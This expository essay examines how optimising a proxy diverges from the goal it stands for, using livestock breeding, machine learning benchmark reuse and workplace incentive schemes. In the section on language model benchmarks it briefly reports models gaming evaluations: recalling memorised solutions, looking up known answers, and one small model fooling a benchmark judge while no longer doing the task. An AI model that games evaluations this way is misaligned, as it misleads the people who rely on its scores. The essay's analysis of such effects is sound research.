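Selection intensity appears in both formulas, so it cancels from their ratio. Stricter selection lowers fertility sooner, but fertility falls by the same amount for each unit of yield gained. The accuracy of estimated breeding values also cancels, because greater accuracy speeds up both changes by the same factor.

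If fertility falls by the same amount for each unit of yield gained, the gap between proxy and goal keeps growing, but the goal never switches from rising to falling. Let the goal be yield plus w times fertility, both in standard deviations. It changes by 0.527 − 0.058w each generation, so it rises throughout if w is below about 9 and falls from the first generation if w is higher. The goal can rise and then fall only if fertility starts to drop faster per unit of yield, or if each further drop in fertility matters more. For example, a cow that conceives a few days late costs a farmer little, but one that never conceives has no further calves.

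The loss of fertility is also hard to see, because chance alone shifts the average in a herd of 100 cows by about 0.1 standard deviations, more than the 0.06 that one generation loses. Breeders also cannot protect fertility by checking that the chosen parents are fertile. As Walsh stresses, the change in the next generation depends on the parents' breeding values, and their own performance can be a misleading guide to those values.

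### When the exchange rate changes

The formulas work well for a few generations. *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh, 2016) says that over longer periods, the starting population's genetic variances have essentially no predictive power, because selection changes how common each gene is. Genes that improve both traits may spread quickly and stop contributing to the differences between animals. The remaining differences then come increasingly from genes that improve one trait and harm the other, so the correlation between the traits gets worse.

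There is some evidence from pigs that the gap grows under selection. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* cites a study in which the heritability of some traits halved and the correlations between production and fertility became more extreme. *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection* reports a simulation in which strong selection for production lowered fitness as the correlation between the two shifted. But the simulated fitness trait included more of the production trait in each generation, so the result illustrates the mechanism without showing how common it is.

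Limited resources can also change how fast the gap grows. Rauw and colleagues' classic review of side effects (1998) found that animals from populations bred for high production efficiency seem to be at more risk of behavioural, physiological and immunological problems. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* gives the usual explanation: an animal that devotes more resources to production has less left for other demands. It adds that traits outside the breeding goal are at most risk. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about livestock and found that the side effects are often more pronounced in intensive farming.

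An animal that eats more may not have to make this trade. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* describes how selection can raise productivity either by increasing energy intake or by diverting energy from maintenance and activity, depending on how much energy is available. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* cites dairy cows and rabbits that are highly productive without such side effects. A negative correlation is therefore common but not inevitable.

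Natural selection can slow the loss too, because animals that die early or fail to conceive leave no offspring, however well they score. Some traits also reach physical limits.

### A century of maize

In 1896, researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels. They bred some lines for more and others for less, at one generation a year. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations:

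| Content of the kernel | Starting population | Selected upwards | Selected downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

After a century, the lines bred for more oil or protein were still responding to selection, but the lines bred for less had stopped. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the halt to measurement limits in the low-oil line and to physiology in the low-protein line. Hill puts the oil content of the low-oil line at almost zero and presumes that the low-protein line had reached the minimum protein a viable seed needs.

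The lines still had genetic variation. When researchers reversed the direction of selection in low lines after 48 generations, oil and protein content rose quickly. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 locations in the genome contributed to the difference in oil content, and that none accounted for more than 2% of it.

These figures describe only the selected traits, so they can't show whether the maize became worse in other ways, but they show that a proxy can rise to several times its starting value over 100 generations without levelling off. The floor in the downward lines limits the proxy but gives little reassurance about the goal, because if Hill is right about protein, selection stopped working only when the seeds could barely survive.

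Commercial maize breeders selected for something closer to their goal. Hill reports that in trials that grew old and new US varieties side by side, yield rose by about 1% for each later year of introduction over the 70 years from 1930.

### Broilers

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, have changed more than any other livestock under continuous selection. Hill summarizes two trials that compared commercial birds with a line from 1957. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.8 kg, the commercial birds of 1991 weighed 3.1 kg, and those of 2001 weighed almost 4 kg. Breast yield had nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%. The researchers fed both kinds of bird old and modern diets and found that genes accounted for at least 80% of the difference.

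Eight-week weight showed no sign of levelling off, rising by an average of 68 grams a year between 1957 and 1991 and 82 grams a year in the following decade.

Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed how well 51,000 birds from 176 flocks could walk. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, even though farmers had already culled some lame birds.

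Heart problems are also common in fast-growing broilers. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* cites estimates, now about 25 years old, that 17–35% of these birds have disturbed heart rhythms, compared with probably less than 1% in slow-growing breeds. When researchers cut fast-growing birds' feed to roughly 60% of what they would have eaten, the rate fell below 2%, so the problem depends on how fast the birds actually grow as well as on their genes.

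That result makes growth a likely cause of the heart disorders, but the evidence that it causes lameness is less direct. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* warns against blaming selection for growth alone, because breeders changed weight, breast size and body proportions at the same time. Lighting, feed and infection also differ between farms. The survey by Knowles and colleagues measured walking during only one period, so it can't show how lameness rose with each generation of selection.

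Later selection corrected some of the damage. According to Hill, broilers' leg quality and survival improved after breeders gave these traits higher priority. Leg quality did not recover fully, since Knowles and colleagues still found many lame birds in 2008. Selection also reduced fat. In 1991, commercial carcasses had 5.9 percentage points more fat than those of the 1957 line, and by 2001 the difference had fallen to 5.3 points, although the birds had become much heavier.

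Whether broiler breeding ended in a net loss depends on whose goal we consider. A producer may accept some lame birds in exchange for nearly five times the weight at eight weeks, but lameness harms the bird and brings it no benefit.

### Milk and fertility

Dairy cattle provide the best measurement of an unintended harm from selection, because the University of Minnesota has kept a line of Holstein cows without selection since 1964. A second line, kept in the same conditions, was continuously selected for milk. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, report that yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line and followed the national trend in the selected line.

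Between 1964 and 2004, the average US Holstein's annual milk yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and the time cows needed to conceive rose by about 30 days. Both trends were almost straight lines, so each extra 1,000 kg of milk came with a delay of about six days. The gap between proxy and goal widened steadily, but these figures alone don't show a point at which higher yield began to lower the cows' overall value.

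The unselected line rules out poorer management as the main cause of the decline, since both groups lived under the same conditions. Ma and colleagues also compared the cows' DNA and found that selection had affected about 40% of the genome, including regions with 198 genes known to influence fertility. In those regions, genetic variants that raised milk yield tended to lower pregnancy rates more strongly than variants elsewhere did. This supports a genetic explanation but doesn't identify which genes caused the decline.

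Breeders also selected for looks. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* describes a preference for angular cows, which looked as if they gave more milk. Angular cows carry less body fat, and body condition affects health and fertility, so selecting for this second proxy probably made the decline worse.

### Adding fertility to the index

Breeders can correct a proxy by adding the traits it leaves out. A selection index is a weighted sum of several traits, and breeders choose the animals with the highest sum. In the example with a heritability of 0.30 for yield and 0.04 for fertility, suppose the two traits are uncorrelated in the cows' own performance. Selecting on yield plus 0.82 times fertility, both in standard deviations, then keeps fertility constant. Yield still rises by 0.37 standard deviations a generation, compared with 0.53 under selection on yield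 alone.

Breeders who keep fertility constant lose 30% of the gain in yield, and the loss is this large because one cow's fertility record is weak evidence about her genes. If they knew every breeding value exactly, they would lose only about 5%. With records on many daughters of each bull, they can estimate breeding values more accurately and lose less of the gain.

Scandinavian breeders put fertility and health into their indexes decades ago. Between 1985 and 2005, the fertility of dairy cattle fell worldwide, but several measures of it stayed roughly constant in Norwegian Reds. This compares different breeds on different farms, so the index may not explain the whole difference. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility since 1994, and *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports a rising genetic trend in fertility among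 their Holstein bulls.

In the United States, breeders had no national genetic evaluation of fertility until 2003. That evaluation uses daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day period. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that this rate has risen since 2000, reversing the earlier decline. The rise seems to have begun before the new evaluation could have had much effect, and actual pregnancy rates rose more than the genetic trend. Better management, including programmes that use hormones to time insemination, therefore also contributed.

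Genes still make a large difference to fertility. In herds that managed all their cows alike, first-time mothers in the top quarter for predicted pregnancy rate conceived 165 days after calving, and those in the lowest quarter after 195 days. Among older cows the difference was 36 days. The population therefore still has enough genetic variation to recover about the 30 days lost, but a rising trend doesn't mean that US cows have regained the fertility of 1964.

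Daughter pregnancy rate is itself a proxy. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* explains that a cow can score well because she ovulates sooner after calving, needs fewer inseminations, or shows stronger sexual behaviour, which helps farmers notice when to inseminate her. *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes* adds that the rate does not count how many inseminations a pregnancy took. US evaluations have therefore included conception rates since 2010.

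### Selecting hens by the cage

An index doesn't help when the fault lies in whose performance breeders measure. Hens in group cages may peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen that lays many eggs may do so at her neighbours' expense. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, write the total effect of a hen's genes on a group of n birds as

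A_D + (n − 1)A_S,

where A_D is the effect on her own performance and A_S the effect on each companion.

Suppose a hen in a cage of nine has genes that add ten eggs a year to her own output but reduce the output of each of the other eight hens by two. The cage's yearly output changes by 10 − 16 = −6 eggs. Breeders who keep the best individual layers would spread these genes and lower the flock's output, and stricter selection would lower it faster. The trait they measure, individual egg output, would itself decline in the next generation.

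Whether selecting the longest-lived hens improves survival depends on how the genes that help a hen survive affect her companions. For crossbred hens with unrelated companions, Ellen and colleagues predict that selecting the longest-lived individuals would shorten survival by 8.1 days a generation at a selection intensity of 1, while selecting whole groups of full sisters would lengthen it by 24.1 days. In purebred hens, genes that helped a hen survive tended to help her companions too, so selecting individuals should also lengthen survival.

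Experiments confirm that individual selection can fail. Researchers selected Japanese quail for body weight using only estimates of each bird's genetic effect on its own weight. After six generations, the birds were no heavier and their mortality had increased. Selection that also counted effects on companions made the birds heavier and slightly reduced mortality.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, began with White Leghorn hens in 1982. He housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. The results improved within a few generations:

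| Measure over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival (days) | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, mortality in the group cages matched that of unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). Conditions may also have changed between generations, and Muir had no unselected hens in group cages in these years to rule out that explanation. When researchers compared the lines in group cages in the seventh generation, the selected hens had better plumage than both unselected and commercial hens.

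A later trial under commercial conditions had more modest results. Ellen and colleagues selected individually housed hens by the survival of their relatives in family cages. Compared with unselected hens, the selected line survived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. Selection was weak because survival data come late in a hen's life, and the breeders had to choose parents before they had much of it.

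### Noticing the decline in time

Dairy breeders could reverse the fall in fertility because it happened slowly and the cows kept enough genetic variation. They still needed decades to respond. The US fertility evaluation began 39 years after the starting point of the Minnesota comparison. Groen Kennisnet's *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024) says people usually notice such effects only afterwards, because it takes time to tell a lasting trend from coincidence. Better management also hid part of the decline by compensating for it. An unselected line in the same herd reveals the hidden part, but only if breeders start the line before the decline begins.

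Genomic selection gives breeders less time to notice side effects such as falling fertility. Breeders use thousands of DNA markers to predict an animal's breeding value while it is still young, so they can start each new generation sooner. Hill reports that in US dairy bulls this raised the accuracy of predictions for milk yield from 0.32 to between 0.56 and 0.58. If fertility still fell by the same amount for each extra litre of milk, such an improvement would nearly double both the gain in milk and the loss of fertility per generation.

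Misztal and Lourenco (2024) argue in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection* that genomic selection can improve fitness traits that farmers record widely while speeding up the decline of those they seldom record. Their slides, *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, list informal industry reports of poorer survival among sows, worse feet and legs in beef cattle, and more deaths among dairy calves. These reports are cause for concern but do not measure a trend. Tracking genetic correlations over time could reveal problems earlier, but breeders still need better ways to estimate them for the latest generation.

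## Machine learning benchmarks used again and again

Machine learning researchers also keep the best models and build the next generation from them. They judge models by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers. They train models on one part of the collection and hold out the rest, the test set, to measure how well a model handles examples it has not seen. The test score is the proxy, and the goal is accuracy on new examples of the same kind or, more ambitiously, the skill the examples are meant to require.

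A test set gives a fair estimate of a model's accuracy if researchers use it once, but they use popular ones for years. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, counts more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, and each paper may rest on many unpublished trials. When one team publishes a model with a high score, other teams try changes to it and keep those that raise the score further. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" under which whether a new method counts as an advance depends largely on whether it beats the best previous score. Together, the teams are searching for models that score well on the same test pictures, which can fit the models to those pictures even if nobody intends it.

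### How far a reused test could mislead

Suppose a researcher fixes k models before seeing any scores and tests them all on the same n items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a standard limit on the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than ε:

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

On a benchmark with 10,000 items, a single model's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy 95% of the time. The margin that covers every model's score 95% of the time is 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

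This limit no longer holds once researchers choose models based on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers, and about half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those lists and takes their majority answer to each question. A typical kept list is right on only 50.4% of the test questions, but combining the lists adds up their small advantages. The majority answers score about 57% on the test, though they would do no better than chance on new questions.

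| Scores seen | Limit on error, models fixed in advance | Gap from the voting attack | √(k/n), the scale of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 7 points | 32 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 21 points | 100 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives √(k/n) as the scale of the error that such strategies can cause. For 1,000 scores, the worst case is an error of tens of points, although the formula omits a constant factor and this crude attack produces less than a quarter of that error. If ordinary research had caused errors close to the worst case, popular test sets would have become useless within a few years.

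### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether that had happened. They collected 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same sources and labelling instructions as the originals, and tested about a decade's worth of models on them.

Every model did worse on the new tests, losing 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and the better ones lost less. On CIFAR-10, an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. On ImageNet, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If years of selecting models by their scores on the old tests had inflated those scores, the latest models should have lost the most.

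The finding that better models lost less depends partly on the scale used to measure accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's almost doubled. Recht and colleagues got a better fit after converting accuracies to positions on a normal curve, and on that scale these two models lost the same amount. A test that was harder for every model would produce this pattern, so it is still no evidence that the later models had adapted more closely to the old pictures.

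Small differences in difficulty can account for much of the drop. When Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet tests from pictures that a larger share of human labellers had accepted, average accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on one and rose by 2.1 on the other.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then found a fault in how the main ImageNet test had been matched to the original. Acceptance by a handful of labellers is a noisy measure of how clear a picture is, so some pictures passed by luck and were harder than they seemed. This is the regressional effect again, in the construction of the test. Correcting for it left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

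Some of that remainder could come from reuse of the old test. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a loss that affects all models equally. But their results count against a gap that widens as selection continues.

### Thousands of entries to the same competition

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It splits the test items into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public score after each submission but their private score only at the end. Where the split is random, the two parts are equally difficult, so a public score higher than the private one suggests that entrants have adapted to the public items.

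*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores differed by less than 2 points on average, and either was about equally likely to be higher. Five had larger differences, but one of these had a non-random split, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

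There was some adaptation among the top submissions. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, the leading entries scored about one point higher on the public items. The formula for models fixed in advance would allow a difference of 1.1 points there. Across the four largest accuracy competitions, differences too big to be explained by chance were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first attempts. We would expect this order if the gap grew with optimization, but similar models can distort the calculation, and in very large test sets even a tiny difference can be distinguished from chance.

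### Why practice beat the worst case

One explanation is that the models resemble one another. If two models get the same pictures right, chance in the selection of test pictures affects their scores equally, so testing both is little more likely to produce a misleading score than testing one. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that an average pair was right or wrong together on 85% of pictures, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By their calculation, this similarity roughly quadruples the number of models that researchers can safely test. The calculation covers models fixed in advance, so it explains only part of what happened when researchers used earlier test results to choose later models.

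Researchers also ignore most of the information in the scores. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. With a margin of one point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models people submit, so an attacker learns little. In a simulated attack on 4,000 test labels, scores on an ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while scores on the new one stayed within the range of chance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) argues that researchers follow a similar rule without being told to, because they tend to publish only significant improvements. The textbook doesn't claim that this habit and the similarity between models are a full explanation.

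An automatic search can act on even tiny differences in score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that try many training settings and keep the ones with the best validation score. A search overtunes when its final settings do worse on new data than settings it had already found, so the goal gets worse while the proxy improves. This happened in about 40% of the searches. The rate varied with the type of model, and some neural networks were among the more susceptible.

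### What changed with language models

Image researchers mostly trained their models on one known set of pictures and tested them on another. Developers of language models train on huge collections of text from the internet, which may also contain the test questions and their answers. The Max Planck essay compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam, and suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Rankings have also become less stable. Benchmarks now often combine scores from many tasks, and adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

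A score can therefore lose its value in four ways:

- Adaptive choice: developers pick models by their scores and pick up the luck in those scores.
- Exposure: the model has seen the test items or their answers in training.
- Faulty items: the test rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones.
- Wrong skill: the items are sound, but the skill they measure differs from the one people want.

Adaptive choice became easier to see on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

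This is best-of-n selection with n = 27. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the highest rating would exceed the true one by about two standard errors on average. Testing 270 such versions would raise that gap only to about 2.8 standard errors, so it grows slowly. But the gap can still decide the order of closely matched models, especially if competitors test only one version each.

### Answers in the training data

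In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the popular language model benchmark GSM8k with new problems of similar style and difficulty, as Recht and colleagues had done with tests for image classifiers. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new test, GSM1k, than on GSM8k, but the leading models of the time lost little. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorized the benchmark. All the models could still solve many of the new problems.

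The evidence of exposure is more direct for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions. Google's model reproduced one solution when given only the problem's identification number.

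GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model recalled its name from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems make up 6.2 points of the total score, about as much as the best published score had gained in six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Exposure could therefore affect scores as much as recent progress has, but the comparison doesn't show that exposure caused that progress. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, or how many of these 31 problems earlier models had solved.

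### Faults that appear near the top

OpenAI found those near-impossible problems while auditing 138 that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked fixes for several bugs when the description covered only one.

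OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. The table shows how the faults affect the score as models improve, assuming that nobody can solve those 82 problems honestly and that all the others are fair.

| Fair problems solved | Benchmark score | Share of failures caused by faulty problems |
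|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 42% | 28% |
| 75% | 63% | 44% |
| 95% | 79% | 80% |

The number of faulty problems stays the same, but they account for a fifth of the failures of a weak model that scores 21% and four fifths of the failures of a strong one that scores 79%. A developer has little reason to suspect the test at the lower score, but at the higher score most of the apparent room for improvement is due to faults in the test.

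OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The figure was 27.4% in an automated review with a final human check, and 34.1% in a review by a separate group of engineers. Both reviews covered only tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults the filter overlooked.

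A pass rate of 80.3% is possible only if the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests too weak to reject incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. A model may also pass by guessing or remembering a requirement that the task doesn't state. Broken tasks can therefore push a score above a model's real ability as well as below it.

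OpenAI's own models compete on both benchmarks, so outside checks matter. The research institute Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark in September 2026, but a rating is weaker evidence than a second audit of the same problems. Cursor found that a model looked up known solutions, which supports the narrower concern that public answers inflate scores, even when the model hasn't memorized them.

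### Which gaps grow with optimization

| Cause | What makes the gap grow | Likely shape | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice | Acting on more scores | Slow growth in ordinary use, fast growth under a deliberate attack | Usually keeps rising, though an automatic search can go past its best |
| Exposure | More test material in the training data | Rises until the model has memorized every item it could not otherwise solve | Changes little |
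| Faulty items | Nothing, since the faults are fixed | Bounded by the share of faulty items, and visible mainly near the top | Unaffected by the faults themselves |
| Wrong skill | More effort spent on the score at the expense of other skills | Can widen until the score reaches its maximum | Can level off or fall |

The shapes for exposure and wrong skill are inferences, because no study here varied either one step by step while measuring the goal separately. The evidence on wrong skill is reassuring for image classifiers. The Max Planck essay reports that models kept their ImageNet ranking when researchers retrained them on ImageNot, a set of noisy web pictures designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. Work on ImageNet's tasks, such as telling spaniels apart, had therefore also produced methods that worked better on other images.

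That result may not extend to a benchmark whose judge a model can learn to fool. Liu and colleagues' small model beat a much stronger one in creative writing on a public benchmark, even though the small model had stopped doing the tasks. Stronger optimization had made it better at fooling the judge.

Fresh, private questions reduce the gaps caused by adaptive choice and exposure, but a new set with the same design as the old one has the same faults and may still measure the wrong skill. Some benchmark developers instead add questions that current models fail. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress on benchmarks built this way can stall after a few rounds.

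Faulty items can also make exposure more of a problem, even though their number is fixed. Once a model solves nearly all the fair problems, it can raise its score much further only by meeting requirements that the descriptions leave out, for example by reproducing memorized solutions. Developers who keep selecting models by score will then tend to favour those that have seen the answers.

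## Pay and targets in organizations

Unlike models that developers choose by benchmark score, people react when their pay or jobs depend on a measure, because they can look for ways to raise it. In a workplace, the closest equivalent of optimization strength is the size of the incentive, such as the bonus for each extra unit of the measure.

### How strong a bonus should be

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is a mismatch between the effort a measure rewards and the effort the employer values. Risk is variation in the measure that the worker cannot control. The model below leaves out risk.

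A worker can divide effort among many tasks. The mix of tasks that raises the measure fastest differs from the mix that raises true value fastest. If each mix is a direction, the angle between these two represents the distortion. In this example the angle is about 53° (its cosine is 0.6), the same as between the delivery robot's proxy and its goal. A unit of effort raises the measure by 1 when spent on the best mix for the measure, and raises true value by 1 when spent on the best mix for true value. The worker's disutility from effort is half the effort squared.

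If the employer pays b per unit of the measure, the worker puts in b units of effort in the measure's direction. Beyond that level, extra effort would cost more than it earns. The measure rises by b and true value by 0.6b. The employer has to compensate the worker for the cost of the effort, b²/2, so the net value is

0.6b − b²/2.

| Bonus per unit (b) | Gain in the measure | Gain in true value | Cost of effort | Net value |
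|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | −0.80 |

Net value peaks at a bonus of b = 0.6, returns to zero at 1.2 and is negative beyond that. The gap between the measure and true value is 0.4b, so it grows with the bonus. True value before costs never falls, however, and the net loss arises because the worker's effort costs more than it produces.

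Paying people on a perfect measure can also cause a net loss if the bonus is large enough to make them work harder than the work is worth. With a cosine of 1, net value is b − b²/2, which peaks at b = 1 and reaches zero at b = 2. With a cosine of 0.6, both points come at smaller bonuses, and the best possible net value falls from 0.5 to 0.18. An employer who mistakes this measure for a perfect one would set b = 1 and still gain 0.1. At that bonus, a net loss requires a cosine below 0.5.

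### When a bonus takes effort from other tasks

True value itself falls only if effort on the measured task leaves less for something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) adds this tradeoff to the model. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to sacrifice pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the basic skills in the test.

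Both sides can be right about the same teacher. Suppose she spends ten hours a week on tested skills and ten on untested ones. Pupils need both, so the value of her teaching is the square root of the product of the two amounts. For each dollar of bonus per mark, she spends two more hours on tested skills and one fewer on untested ones.

| Bonus per mark | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Value of the teaching |
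|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| $2.50 | 15 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| $5 | 20 | 5 | 10.0 |
| $8 | 26 | 2 | 7.2 |
| $10 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The value rises at first because the teacher works longer hours. It peaks at a bonus of $2.50, and above $5 there is a net loss, although marks would keep rising. The turning point depends on pupils needing both kinds of skill. If an hour spent teaching either kind were always worth the same, the value would rise throughout. Similarly, a fixed trade-off between milk and fertility in cattle produces no turning point.

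Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the case in which nobody can measure the untested skills. It is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂/C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on tested and untested skills, respectively, and the fraction is the amount of effort on untested skills that each unit of effort on tested skills displaces. If the displaced effort is worth more than the effort that replaces it, the best bonus is negative, which amounts to a penalty on high marks. A teacher can easily lower marks to escape that penalty, so in practice the best bonus is zero. This holds even if the test measures the tested skills perfectly.

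In their most extreme case, workers don't mind which task they do and will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Even a tiny bonus then moves all their effort to the measured task. If the unmeasured task is essential, the work loses all its value as soon as there is any bonus, not at some later turning point, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a strong bonus in the first job cannot draw effort from the second. Directly rewarding the tasks that are hard to measure may not help. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on managers' incentives, argues that stronger incentives on a poorly measured task would make gaming worse.

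### Job training in the United States

Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the US government funded local agencies to train disadvantaged people, with the goal of improving their skills and earning power. It gave awards to agencies that met standards based on how many trainees had jobs and what they earned. The standards did not account for how trainees would have done without the training.

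Carolyn Heinrich, in a case study published alongside a review by Courty and Marschke, describes an applicant who had lost a skilled, well-paid job and hoped his employer would call him back. An intake worker saw him as an easy placement and enrolled him. When the employer called him back, the training provider got credit for the placement.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the short-run measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the long-run effects of training. They also found that picking promising applicants made little difference to the programme's efficiency. The first finding may explain the second. If applicants' job prospects barely predict how much training will help them, choosing applicants by their prospects is close to choosing at random.

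Courty and Marschke, in *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, tested for distortion by comparing how closely a measure tracked the true goal before and after JTPA started rewarding it. If agencies find ways to raise the measure without helping trainees, this association should weaken. They applied the test when JTPA introduced measures of how trainees were doing some time after they left, and found some evidence of weakening. This is evidence of distortion but not of harm, because the goal can still improve while the measure tracks it less closely, as in the all-normal model.

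Job-training agencies had 90 days after a person's training ended to report whether that person had a job. Agencies tended to report employed trainees at once and keep the others enrolled in case they found work. Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

Agencies also timed their reports around the end of the programme year, because they earned an award only if their yearly rate reached a fixed standard. Suppose the standard is 60%, and an agency has reported 100 trainees and still has 30 jobless ones enrolled on the last day:

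- If 90 of the 100 had jobs, the agency can report all 30 and still finish at 69%.
- If 70 had jobs, it can report only 16, and holds back the other 14 until next year.
- If 55 had jobs, it has already lost the award, so it reports all 30 to start the next year without them.

The data fit this pattern. Agencies that were far above or far below the standard reported jobless trainees sooner than those close to it.

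Courty and Marschke found signs that such reporting harmed the training as well as changing the figures. Training raised earnings less at agencies that used these tactics more, and less for people who received it in June, at the end of the programme year. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short that month. The comparison between agencies is weaker evidence than the June results, because badly run agencies may both train people poorly and have more reason to adjust their figures.

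Federal officials tried to correct the measures, but one correction backfired. They dropped the measure of cost per placement because they believed it pushed agencies towards quick, cheap services. Agencies then offered more classroom vocational training, which was the longest and most expensive of the main kinds of training and raised earnings the least. The cost measure had been discouraging a poor use of money. Dropping it offset the benefit of a better change, measuring employment three months after trainees left instead of on the day they left.

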